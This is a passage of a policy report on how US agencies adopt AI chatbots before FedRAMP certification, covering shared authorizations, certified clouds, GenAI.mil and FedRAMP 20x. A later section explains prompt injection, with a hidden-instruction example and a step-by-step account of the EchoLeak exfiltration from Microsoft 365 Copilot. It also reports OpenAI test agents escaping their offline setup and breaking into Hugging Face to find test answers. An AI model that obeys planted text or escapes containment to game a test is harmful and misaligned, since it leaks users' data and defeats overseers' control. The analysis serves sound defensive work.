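An agency can skip much of the review work if another agency has already reviewed the product. It asks for the authorization letter and supporting security package, checks whether the first agency's use and data resemble its own, and tests the parts it must configure. Its authorizing official must then issue a separate authorization, because M-24-15 does not let one agency accept risk for another. Agencies with similar needs can also pool their staff and authorize a service jointly.

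The first agency's package may leave gaps. If that agency reviewed a chatbot only for use with public documents, it had little reason to check how the provider separates one customer's medical records from another's. The legal presumption of adequacy applies to packages that FedRAMP has certified, so the second agency has to decide for itself how much to trust the first agency's review.

GSA considered this route for ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson said GSA was open to sharing its authorization letter and package with authorizing officials at other agencies while the FedRAMP review was pending, according to FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies*. Another person familiar with the plan told FedScoop that agencies could adopt the product early based on GSA's authorization. Some agencies were already pursuing their own authorizations.

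It is not clear what GSA had available to share. Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) reported, when the deal was announced, that GSA had an "authority to use" for the product. In NIST's framework, this is an official's decision to use a service based on another organisation's package. FedRAMP had no package for ChatGPT Enterprise then, so GSA must have relied on some other evidence. FedScoop wrote later that month that GSA was apparently still developing an ATO with OpenAI. GSA may have first approved limited use by its own staff and then started on a fuller package, but this is a guess.

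The sharing plan seems to have had little public result. No agency appears to have announced that it adopted ChatGPT on GSA's authorization. HHS called its own authorization "HHS ChatGPT", but it may still have relied on GSA's evidence, because it would have needed its own authorization even if it had reused all of that evidence. From 2 September OpenAI also had a priority place in FedRAMP's queue, which made a substitute less urgent. As of November 2026, though, GSA still advises agencies buying AI cloud services to use an existing ATO from another agency.

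### Renting the model from a certified cloud

An agency can use an AI developer's model through a cloud that already has FedRAMP approval, without using the developer's servers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had this approval for their government clouds before most AI developers had applied for it. The cloud company runs a copy of the model in its data centres, and the agency's software sends requests to that copy.

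The agency's authorizing official signs an authorization to operate (ATO) for its system, relying on the cloud company's FedRAMP package for the servers and the service that runs the model. The agency has to supply the rest, which can include the chat window, the instructions given to the model and any connection to case files, and nobody outside the agency reviews those parts.

The official also has to check that the approval covers the exact model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers through Bedrock and lists which ones FedRAMP and defence approvals cover. In May 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced FedRAMP High approval for four models in AWS's government regions: two versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Meta's Llama. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), published less than three weeks later,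 refers to "Claude models" in general. A buyer who read only Anthropic's page could have assumed that every version was approved.

OpenAI's GPT models joined them on 25 June 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). They are approved at High, while OpenAI's own service has reached only Moderate. An agency with High data could therefore build on a GPT model in Amazon's cloud.

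OpenAI offers ChatGPT Gov, a chat application that an agency installs and manages in its own account on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Buyers could confuse it with ChatGPT for FedRAMP, a service that OpenAI runs for the customer, but ChatGPT Gov leaves the agency with much more of the security work.

### One Claude model, three approvals

If the pensions agency wanted Claude to summarize claimants' medical files, it could use the same model through Bedrock, Anthropic's government product, or Anthropic's commercial product. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude for government* and the company's support pages.

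| Part of the service | Claude in Bedrock, government regions | Claude for Government | Claude Enterprise, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that run the model | AWS's FedRAMP High approval | Palantir's FedRAMP High approval | A private attestation to a NIST standard |
| Which models | Those on AWS's approved list | Anthropic's latest commercial releases | Outside FedRAMP's review |
| Chat window | The agency builds or buys one | Anthropic's desktop app | Anthropic's app |
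| Log-in settings, activity logs, staff rules | The agency's ATO | The agency's ATO | The agency's ATO |
| Connection to claimants' files | The agency's ATO | The agency's ATO | The agency's ATO |

Claude for Government runs in a cloud environment belonging to Palantir, a data analysis company that lets other software firms use its approvals. FedScoop reported that Anthropic began using this arrangement in April 2025, while it was still interested in getting its own FedRAMP authorization. The approval covers the environment that the desktop app connects to, but the app runs on the caseworker's computer, which the agency has to secure.

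For commercial Claude Enterprise, Anthropic points to a letter from an outside firm attesting that the product meets NIST SP 800-171. Customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to read the letter. NIST wrote that standard for contractors and other organizations that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own systems. The letter is useful evidence for an authorizing official, but it is not a FedRAMP certification.

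The pensions agency could easily end up with the wrong product. The one-dollar deal in August 2025 covered both Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, but GSA described only the government version as supporting FedRAMP High work. A manager who knew only that "Claude" was in the deal and approved at High could open commercial accounts, mistakenly believing that the approval covered them.

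Similarly, OpenAI's customers cannot convert an existing ChatGPT Enterprise workspace into a FedRAMP one. OpenAI can move the users and their conversations once, but the agency has to set up a new workspace and choose its settings again. FedRAMP therefore tells agencies to confirm they are using the certified version before they rely on the package.

### Platforms the government builds itself

An agency can also build its own chat interface and connect it to models from several developers, as with DHSChat and the State Department's StateChat. Such platforms can fall outside FedRAMP's scope because each serves a single agency. The agency decides who can log in, what the platform records and which models it offers. It also has to find and fix bugs in its code.

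GSA's USAi applies the idea across agencies. According to FedTech (2025), it offers models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI on one site, so staff can compare them without a separate contract for each. GSA launched it in August 2025 as a six-month trial. Its team prepared the ATO documentation, signed a memorandum of understanding with each partner agency, and set up dedicated environments. A GSA official approves the platform, but each partner agency is still responsible for the risk to its own data.

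FedTech calls USAi "FedRAMP-compliant", but FedRAMP has no status by that name. The exclusion for single-agency systems does not seem to apply, because USAi is a shared service. If partner agencies rely on GSA's approval alone, a weakness in USAi would affect all of them, much as a weakness in a FedRAMP package does.

GSA presented USAi as a place to test tools before buying them, but it has become closer to a permanent service than a trial. By June 2026 more than 25 agencies were using it, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, MeriTalk reported. GSA was also preparing to recover its costs starting in fiscal 2027, and its buying page now lists a platform fee plus usage costs.

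### The defence route and GenAI.mil

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, adds its own approval for cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews a service against the department's cloud security requirements, usually starting from a FedRAMP package, and grants a *provisional authorization* at one of four impact levels. Like a FedRAMP certification, this authorization does not permit any particular use, so an authorizing official must still sign an ATO for the defence system that will rely on the service.

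| Impact level | Information it covers |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-risk unclassified information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including that of unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret |

The numbering skips 1 and 3 because the department merged them into 2 and 4. These levels are separate from the Low, Moderate and High ratings that civilian agencies use. Claude on Google's cloud, for example, has FedRAMP High approval but not level 5.

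The department's main chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, works at level 5. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government, which the War Department (2025) called the first of several models.

| Date | What happened | Reported users |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The platform opens with Gemini | 80,000 |
| April 2026 | The department adds a newer Gemini model | More than 1.3 million |
| June 2026 | A senior official gives new figures | 1.5 million |
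| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government go live | More than 1.7 million |

The April figure comes from Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), and the December and June figures come from The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Fortune (2026) reported the August total, out of a workforce of about three million. MeriTalk describes the 1.7 million as "unique users", which would include anyone who logged in only once.

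Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, blamed the slow start on confusion about where to find the tool and what staff could do with it. "The rules were unclear, so we just blew through that," he said. He probably meant that the department cleared up the confusion, though "blew through" could also mean that it paid the rules little attention.

The defence route was not especially quick for new suppliers. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February that the platform had added Grok just before Christmas and was deploying ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). But both products went live only on 31 August, 203 days after the ChatGPT announcement. Civilian agencies had waited 264 days between the one-dollar deal and OpenAI's Moderate authorization. The intervals start from different kinds of event, and level 5 is a more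 demanding standard, but a separate military process did not reduce the wait to a few weeks.

Level 5 is the highest level for sensitive unclassified data, according to DefenseScoop. It permits controlled unclassified information, which HHS had ruled out for ChatGPT in its privacy form. Authorization to handle secret data is much harder to get, Breaking Defense notes.

Claude is missing from the platform (SecureWorld, 2026), although Anthropic was among the four companies that won defence AI contracts worth up to $200 million. The reason is probably the political dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Security approval was not the obstacle, because Claude had been available at level 5 through Amazon since 2025.

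### Are these routes a reasonable substitute?

One argument for letting agencies deploy AI before FedRAMP certifies it is speed. HHS planned to approve ChatGPT 23 days after the deal, while FedRAMP's first certification took 156 days. If the tool is useful and staff keep sensitive data out of it, the extra months of access have some value, and they give employees an alternative to private accounts.

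Agencies also know things about their own offices that FedRAMP cannot. A security officer at HHS knows which offices handle patient records, which staff need the tool, and what damage a leak would do. FedRAMP's reviewers can judge a provider's encryption, but they cannot judge whether a particular office should use a chatbot at all.

This argument depends on the quality of the agency's review. HHS had the local knowledge, but its privacy form contradicted the vendor's terms, and its e-mail to staff apparently contradicted the form. These contradictions don't prove that the technical review was poor, but a reviewer with more time, or a second reader, should catch such mistakes.

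Audits suggest the problem extends beyond one department. *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security* (2026), published by CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, examined 35 audit reports on cloud security from 2014 to 2024. Thirteen found weaknesses in how agencies assessed and authorized their systems. This share can't be read as a government-wide failure rate, because auditors tend to look where they expect trouble, and some agencies may have fixed the problems since. Most of the reports also predate the spread of generative AI. Still, the same offices would have to review an uncertified chatbot without FedRAMP's help.

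Separate reviews are also expensive. If ten agencies each reviewed the same chatbot, the total would be about $690,000 at HHS's average cost for sponsoring most of its services, or $3.8 million at VA's. Much of that would pay for ten teams to study the same servers. Package sharing would avoid most of this duplication, but unfortunately there is little record of GSA's plan to share ChatGPT's package.

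Renting a model from a certified cloud is the strongest of the civilian routes. An outside assessor has examined the servers, FedRAMP has reviewed the results, and the agency can concentrate on its own software. But the agency needs people to build and maintain that software, and small agencies often lack them. A shared platform such as USAi may be safer for them than a rushed ATO if GSA's review is sound.

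None of this gives the government a reliable list of who is using which AI tools, and some agencies lack such a list even for themselves. In 2024 the Interior Department's inspector general found that the department's inventory of cloud systems was incomplete, and CIGIE warns that systems missing from that inventory also do not go through the department's authorization process. FedRAMP's own records may be no more reliable, since its marketplace counts only one ATO letter for ChatGPT Enterprise.

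## Does FedRAMP's faster process close the gap?

Agencies would have less reason to improvise if FedRAMP could certify an AI service soon after its release. FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, is the programme's attempt to do that. It changes the evidence providers submit and lets them apply without an agency sponsor. FedRAMP set a goal of deciding within 30 days of receiving a package.

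### From descriptions to tests

Under Rev5, a provider describes in writing how it meets each security control, while under 20x it shows that its service achieves a set of outcomes called the Key Security Indicators. According to *FedRAMP Certification Requirements*, a guide from the consultancy Elevate Consult, there are 46 indicators in ten families. They cover, for example, who can log in, how the provider records changes to the service, and whether it can recover from a failure.

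In the first pilot, FedRAMP expected a review to go roughly as follows:

1. The provider tests its service against the indicators, and an assessor verifies the results.
2. The provider submits a package that software can read as well as people. It marks each test "true", "false" or "partial" and links to the evidence.
3. FedRAMP's reviewers go through the package with the provider and the assessor.
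4. The provider supplies what was missing and adds instructions for setting up the product securely.
5. The reviewers hold exercises in which the provider talks through imaginary incidents, and then decide.

A successful service received a certification for twelve months and had to keep reporting its results.

The final rules, which FedRAMP (2026) published in June, are stricter for the higher classes. A Class B provider should have at least one automated check for each indicator, a Class C provider must have two, and a Class D provider must have four. Class C also requires six months of past results, and Class D requires 18. A new service without those results can still apply if its provider has the checks running and agrees to build up that history. This exception helps new AI products, but it gives agencies less history to judge them by.

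The package must also show the state of the service within the past seven days, and for Class B and above, the independent assessment can't be more than three months old.

### One indicator in two forms

Under one indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), providers should use secure passwordless login where feasible, and otherwise strong passwords with a second step that resists phishing. A physical security key qualifies because it works only on the genuine website, whereas a criminal can trick someone into typing a texted code into a fake site. FedRAMP links this indicator to 17 entries in NIST's catalogue of controls.

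The table shows how Quill's vendor might prove the point under each process. The Rev5 wording is invented, and the 20x column follows a sample file from Platform28, a software company.

| | Rev5 | 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A paragraph in the security plan: "All Quill users log in with two factors. The security team reviews the settings every year." | Settings exported from the log-in system: second factor required; security keys allowed; texted, e-mailed and app codes refused; no fallback |
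| Check | The assessor interviews staff and examines the settings | Software repeats the export continuously, and the assessor examines the test |
| How current it is | As of the last assessment | As of the last run, which the file dates |

Platform28 wrote its sample for a separate indicator on phishing-resistant log-in. FedRAMP has since removed that indicator, but the current one has the same requirement wherever passwords are still used.

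If an engineer turned texted codes back on in March, the Rev5 paragraph would look correct until someone next checked the settings, but the next export would show the change.

But the export covers only the systems the provider included. Platform28 lists forgotten administrator consoles among the common mistakes, and if Quill's vendor had forgotten one, every run would still pass. A second automated check, such as a search of the log-in records for sessions that used only a password, might catch the omission. The assessor's most important job under 20x is therefore to judge whether the provider's tests are good.

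Some indicators are hardly suited to automated checks. One requires continuing review of executives' support for the provider's security goals, and under the Class C rule it needs two automated methods, like every other indicator. A program can count meetings or money spent, but neither is good evidence of executive support.

### Certification without a sponsor

In its January 2026 proposal, *RFC-0023 Rev5 Program Certifications (No Sponsor Required)*, FedRAMP called sponsorship the biggest challenge for cloud providers. It had relied on sponsors because each initial Rev5 authorization could cost the government hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sponsorship spread that cost across agencies. Doing all the work centrally would have cost considerably more than FedRAMP's highest budget, about $25 million.

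Under 20x, FedRAMP issues every initial certification itself, so reviews have to become much cheaper. It expects a 20x review to cost a tiny fraction of the old price because software can check much of the evidence.

Dropping the sponsor requirement also removes one of the pressures in the GCC High case, because a 20x applicant doesn't need a government customer that might press for approval. The applicant may still have government customers, as ChatGPT Enterprise could after the one-dollar deal.

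Someone must also read the security reports that a sponsor would have read. FedRAMP proposed to do a minimum of this monitoring itself for Rev5 services without a sponsor, which would add to the work of a small office.

### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

FedRAMP kept changing the 20x requirements during the pilots. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced a stable replacement, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which cover both 20x and Rev5. The rules run until the end of 2028, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026).

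| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | 20x applications open for Class A |
| 10 August 2026 | A temporary Rev5 route opens for some providers without a sponsor |
| 31 August 2026 | 20x applications open for Classes B and C |
| 1 January 2027 | The rules become mandatory for everyone, including services certified earlier |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |

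The temporary route is for providers that lost their sponsor or had already reached the old "FedRAMP Ready" status. FedRAMP estimated that it could complete 40 to 50 such certifications in a year.

After June 2027, 20x will be the only way for a new service to get certified. FedRAMP plans to offer Class D, the nearest equivalent of High, in early 2027. If Class D is delayed by half a year, new services for the most sensitive unclassified data will have no way to get certified until it becomes available.

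### Which AI services went first

The Chief Information Officers Council, which represents agencies' technology chiefs, asked FedRAMP on 12 August 2025 to give chatbots priority. This was six days after GSA announced the one-dollar ChatGPT deal. FedRAMP published its criteria six days later. A service had to be a chatbot for routine use by federal workers and meet five conditions:

1. Enterprise features: single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, access based on a person's role, and live usage statistics.
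2. Data separation: whatever a model learns from a customer's data stays with that customer unless the customer agrees otherwise.
3. Demand: at least five of the 24 largest agencies want the service, or the Council specifically recommends it.
4. Availability: agencies can buy it through GSA's schedule.
5. Readiness: the provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The conditions favour large AI developers with a finished business product and a federal sales operation. A small company with an excellent tool for translating benefit letters would not qualify, because the tool is not a general chatbot. It would also struggle to show demand from five large agencies. A company with a nominal-price deal could show that demand more easily, since every agency could afford to try its product. OpenAI had the demand and the Council's recommendation, and ChatGPT Enterprise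 was the first service on the list.

There is a reasonable case for this favouritism, because an hour spent on a product that 20 agencies want helps more employees than an hour spent on one that a single office wants. But it made other companies wait longer. GSA acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

### What the pilots produced

| Stage | Level | Complete or qualifying submissions | Result |
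|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, April to September 2025 | Low | 26 | FedRAMP reviewed 13 during the phase |
| Phase 2, November 2025 to March 2026 | Moderate | 14 | First approvals on 6 March 2026 |
| Full process, from August 2026 | Classes A to C | | Seven Class A and one Class C by early November |

FedRAMP's *Timeline* records 12 initial approvals from Phase 1 and eight from Phase 2, with more to follow. Nearly every finished Phase 1 review thus ended in approval. This doesn't show the reviewers were lenient, because they may have finished the strongest packages first.

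FedRAMP was more selective in Phase 2, admitting only priority AI services, tools agencies needed to handle security evidence, and companies that had passed Phase 1. It found that reviews went faster when the provider clearly defined what would count as a failed test and when the assessor had examined the code behind the tests.

The pilots took longer than planned. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) hoped to open 20x Low and Moderate to everyone by January 2026. Applications for the equivalent classes opened on 31 August 2026, at least seven months late. FedRAMP estimated that the government shutdown accounted for about three months of the delay.

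FedRAMP announced Perplexity's full Class C certification on 2 November, 63 days after applications opened, so the review took at most nine weeks. Perplexity's preparation presumably started earlier. According to Will, the company said the certification allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use its product. Each agency would still need an ATO that covers it.

About 26 other products held pilot certifications at that time, 12 at Class B and roughly 14 at Class C. Most of the 20x certifications agencies can rely on, including ChatGPT's, are therefore still pilot ones. Providers of nearly 100 more products were preparing for certification but had not necessarily applied. FedRAMP wants to certify thousands of services, and its July 2026 test of whether providers answer urgent messages covered 662. Nobody yet knows how quickly 20x will work when dozens of companies submit packages in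 the same month.

### Did reviews fall from a year to five weeks?

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP had completed 114 authorizations in the fiscal year and had cut authorization time from over a year to about five weeks. FedRAMP's own total for the same year is 144 because it was counted later. The total was 114 in July, 124 in late August and 144 when the fiscal year ended on 30 September. Of the 144, 131 were under Rev5 and 13 were under 20x.

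The five weeks cover only FedRAMP's final review, which under Rev5 starts once the sponsor has signed its ATO. Suppose a company in 2024 expected the whole process to take 30 months, including 14 months of final review. If final review now takes one month, the whole process would still take 17 months.

The achievement was real, but GSA wrongly credited it to 20x instead of the old process. By the end of July, 20x had produced only four authorizations. FedRAMP had made clearing the old backlog its priority by December 2024, three months before GSA announced 20x.

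The fair comparison for 20x is with the two to three years a new provider could expect under Rev5 in 2024. ChatGPT Enterprise took 129 days to go from the priority list to its first certification, which is much shorter than that but still much longer than five weeks. It also had more help from FedRAMP than an ordinary applicant will get.

### Who pays the assessor?

Under 20x, as under Rev5, a provider normally chooses and pays the firm that assesses it, so the firm can lose a client by writing a harsh report. Because of this risk, FedRAMP encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence what they would not put in an official report, according to ProPublica.

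A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, used this back channel in 2020. They reportedly said they could barely get the information they needed from Microsoft to assess GCC High properly. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and Coalfire declined to respond. FedRAMP later placed Kratos under a corrective action plan, which Kratos disputed.

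GSA says the arrangement "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should report problems as formal findings. They should, but FedRAMP probably would not have needed a confidential channel if it had trusted assessors to put everything in their reports.

FedRAMP 20x reduces the problem somewhat, because reviewers can look at test results directly and rely less on the assessor's prose. They still need the assessor to judge whether the tests are any good, and assessors in Phase 2 were unsure how deeply to test.

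FedRAMP's January proposal on sponsorless Rev5 certifications would have required a "trusted assessor", meaning a firm with three newly certified clients in the past year and no corrective action. A firm would have lost this status for recommending a grossly incomplete package, which is a useful penalty. But it could have earned the status only if its clients passed, which would have given it another reason to be lenient.

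FedRAMP announced in December 2025 that it would itself assess the first three priority AI services, which presumably included ChatGPT Enterprise. This meant that no assessor depended on the AI company for its fee. But the same office would assess the products and decide on their packages, and its director had already told the board that all three services were likely to finish in January. An outside assessor paid by the government would have avoided both problems.

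### A small office and early certifications

Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp and was announcing record numbers of approvals after the cuts to its staff and budget. GSA replied that FedRAMP now has stronger oversight and repeated that agencies make the risk decisions.

By January 2026, FedRAMP also maintained that its staff could handle more packages than agencies were sending, and fewer than ten were waiting for final Rev5 review at any time. A short queue could mean that reviewers are efficient, but it could also mean that they aren't thorough. A count of the packages FedRAMP refused, with the reasons, would be better evidence.

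Some of the new capacity came from five members of the U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers. They joined in 2025 and examined 20x packages alongside experienced reviewers. Younger technologists may well be better at reading automated tests than people trained on Rev5 documents, but they may find it harder to hold out against a large supplier for years, as FedRAMP tried to do with Microsoft.

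Another criticism is that agencies relied on pilot certifications before the rules were final. FedRAMP granted the first ones in late July 2025 and published the Consolidated Rules eleven months later. Under the Phase 1 terms, a provider had a year after approval to correct failing or partial tests, so a certified service might still have known weaknesses. FedRAMP's marketplace did not distinguish pilot certifications from full ones until 21 October 2026, according to the FedRAMP changelog.

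FedRAMP described the pilots openly from the start, and pilot providers had to publish evidence for agencies and keep reporting. An authorizing official could have found the failing tests by reading the package. For almost 15 months, though, officials who saw only the word "certified" in the marketplace could not have known that it referred to a pilot.

### Which part of the gap does 20x narrow?

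FedRAMP 20x mainly shortens the time that agencies that approve a product early will rely only on their own assessments. Providers no longer have to spend months looking for a sponsor, and the wait for certification has fallen from years to months for the best-supported AI products. Smaller companies should benefit too, but that is still a prediction because FedRAMP has granted only one full Class C certification so far.

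FedRAMP's faster process affects unapproved use indirectly, because agencies still have to act on a certification and have been slow to do so. In fiscal 2025, FedRAMP had more than 350 certified services and recorded 350 new ATOs that reused existing certifications, an average of less than one per service. Agencies do not always send in their ATO letters, so the true number is probably higher. FedRAMP planned to help by having its assessment team walk authorizing officials through the AI packages. If that works, staff will get an official chatbot sooner, and some may stop using private accounts.

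FedRAMP 20x does not narrow the gap left by changes made after approval, since providers can still release new models without waiting for approval. Its automated checks would soon show whether a new release had weakened the log-in settings, but they were not designed to test how the model behaves.

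## What does a security certification leave unexamined in an AI service?

FedRAMP's assessors check how a provider protects the data that agencies give it. An AI model raises further questions because it also generates new content from that data and may act on that content. The table lists some questions that the pensions agency might ask about Quill.

| Question about Quill | What a security assessment can establish |
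|---|---|
| Can a stranger log in to a caseworker's account? | Whether the log-in settings prevent it |
| Could a thief read the stored letters? | Whether the vendor encrypts them, and how |
| Does the vendor repair known flaws? | How quickly it does so |
| Does Quill summarize a medical history correctly? | Nothing |
| Could text hidden in a letter change what Quill does? | Whether some general safeguards are in place |
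| Will Quill use its access only as the caseworker intended? | What Quill's account can reach, but not how Quill will use it |

The model does fall within the assessment. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. But integrity here means that nobody has improperly altered the information. Quill could misstate a claimant's diagnosis in a summary while the original letter stayed intact and well encrypted. A certified chatbot could also have made the mistake in the Victorian court report, which described a doll as an age-appropriate toy.

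The provider must also document any parts of the service that come from other companies and how it limits the risk to federal data. Since 2 November 2026, FedRAMP has listed these parts in its marketplace and shown which ones have their own certification. This information helps an agency find out where its data goes, but not how the model will behave.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. A chatbot receives its developer's rules, the user's question and any attached documents as one stream of text. It is trained to follow instructions and can't reliably distinguish them from text it should only summarize. A claimant could add a line in tiny white type at the foot of a letter, telling Quill to describe the claim as fully documented, and the caseworker would see only an ordinary letter and a favourable summary.

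Programmers found a more reliable fix for a similar problem in older software. If somebody types a database command into a box meant for a surname, the program can mark the entry as data, and the database won't run it. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to mark text for a language model. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters to detect them, which stops more attacks but not all of them. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 letters has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

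The best-known case in an enterprise assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security made public in June 2025. Copilot answers questions using an employee's e-mail and files. Aim's researchers showed that an attack could work like this:

1. The attacker e-mails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader so that they get past Microsoft's filter.
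2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's message along with internal files.
3. The planted instructions lead Copilot to put internal information into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker.

The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

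Log-in controls and encryption would not have stopped this attack, because Copilot had permission to read the files and the request came from the employee's own session. A penetration test, in which an assessor plays the attacker, might have caught it. There is a good case for including prompt injection in such tests, because a leak of this kind clearly breaches confidentiality and so falls within FedRAMP's scope. But prompt injection is not mentioned in the scope rules, so the assessor would have to think of testing for it.

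The danger grows when the model is an *agent*, meaning it can take actions such as searching files or sending messages. NIST's control catalogue includes least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access its work requires. This limits the damage a redirected agent can do, but the agent can still take a permitted action that the user didn't want. The pensions agency might reasonably let Quill read claimants' files and send e-mail, but a planted instruction could then make Quill e-mail a file to a stranger.

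OpenAI's certified version of ChatGPT avoids part of this risk because it has fewer features. OpenAI says it searches a stored copy of the web instead of live pages, so a planted instruction should not be able to make it contact an attacker's site through a search. The stored pages and documents that staff upload could still contain hostile text.

### Does a new model trigger a review?

Rev5 providers used to need the government's permission to make a large change to a certified service. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced that they could send notices instead. FedRAMP said the old requests had been one of the biggest reasons companies built separate government versions, and that it wanted agencies to get new capabilities "without undue delay". Notices are optional for existing Rev5 services until 2027, with a grace period that ends in June.

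The current rules are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). The provider decides for itself which type of change it is making.

| Type of change | Example for Quill | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Installing a minor security patch | Follow its normal procedures, with no formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a new model to the approved chat service | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
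| Transformative | Sending claimants' letters to another company's AI service for the first time | Give notice 30 business days before starting, again 10 business days before, and again afterward |
| Change of class | Moving from Class C to Class D | Undergo a new assessment |

FedRAMP lists "adding models to existing approved AI services" as an adaptive change, provided that no federal data goes to a new service. A new model inside a certified service therefore requires a notice but no prior review, and the notice may arrive after staff have started using the model.

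Even a transformative change doesn't normally need approval. If parts of the change require human judgment, the provider should bring in an assessor first. Agencies get about six weeks' notice to decide whether to keep using the service. FedRAMP can require a provider to get approval in advance if it is under a corrective action plan or a similar agreement.

FedRAMP has a reasonable case for not reviewing every model, since agencies would usually be several versions behind if it did. But its categories of change fit AI awkwardly. An adaptive change is supposed to bring no significant new security risk, while one sign of a transformative change is that it alters the service's risk profile. FedRAMP's example classifies a new model as adaptive, even though the model can run on the same servers, behind the same log-in, and still be much better at breaking into computers or much easier to redirect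 with hostile text.

Providers must keep records of how they classified each change, and FedRAMP can ask to see them. They must also list transformative changes in quarterly reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A provider that classed a new model as adaptive would not have to list it there.

An agency may not be able to avoid the change by staying on the old model. OpenAI offers the latest model family through its certified programming interface, including dated versions, but no legacy models. An agency that built and thoroughly tested software on GPT-5.5 would presumably have to move to a newer model eventually and then repeat its tests.

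### GPT-5.6 and the attack on Hugging Face

The GPT-5.6 models entered OpenAI's certified service in July 2026, the same month one of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's dates put federal access slightly before the attack, although Nextgov/FCW described the models as reaching government weeks after it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late June | OpenAI gives selected partners early access to GPT-5.6 |
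| 9 July | OpenAI releases the models to the public |
| 10 July | Federal customers get them |
| 11 July | OpenAI's test agents first run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack, without naming OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible |
| Late July | HHS staff get access to several GPT-5.6 models |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

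OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off safeguards that block such activity in its public products, and the models had no direct internet access. The models found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three models that agencies received, played a smaller part, reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

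The incident is weak evidence that ChatGPT would attack anything from inside HHS, because the certified chat service has its safeguards on and gives the model far fewer ways to act. But it revealed something relevant about a model agencies were already using that FedRAMP's process had given them no way to learn beforehand. The research systems that the agents took over probably fell outside the certification too, because there is no sign that those systems handled federal data.

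The government had a chance to examine GPT-5.6 before its public release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order encouraging developers of advanced AI to give the government 30 days of access before a release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. OpenAI then staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 as the first leading US model cleared through a government access process.

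The order focused on cybersecurity, and the review led to permission for a public release. The review could not replace an agency's own test of whether the model summarizes benefit claims accurately. According to OpenAI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to carry out long cyberattacks. That evaluation helps in judging how dangerous the model could be in an attacker's hands, but less in judging how a caseworker's chatbot would respond to a hostile letter.

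FedRAMP's rules did not require a review before agencies got the models. If OpenAI treated adding them as an adaptive change and finished on 10 July, its notice was due by 24 July. An agency could have used GPT-5.6 for two weeks before that deadline, and could have learned about the attack from the news three days before it.

HHS could probably have considered OpenAI's first statement before receiving the models in late July, but Nextgov/FCW did not report any new assessment by the department.

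### The warning to slow providers

Waterman cited the attack in his 23 July warning to companies that are slow to fix dangerous flaws. Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports that when attackers can reach a serious flaw from the internet and can probably exploit it, FedRAMP expects the provider to begin reducing the risk within two or four days, depending on the possible harm. Under FedRAMP 20x, providers must check the state of their automated systems at least every three days.

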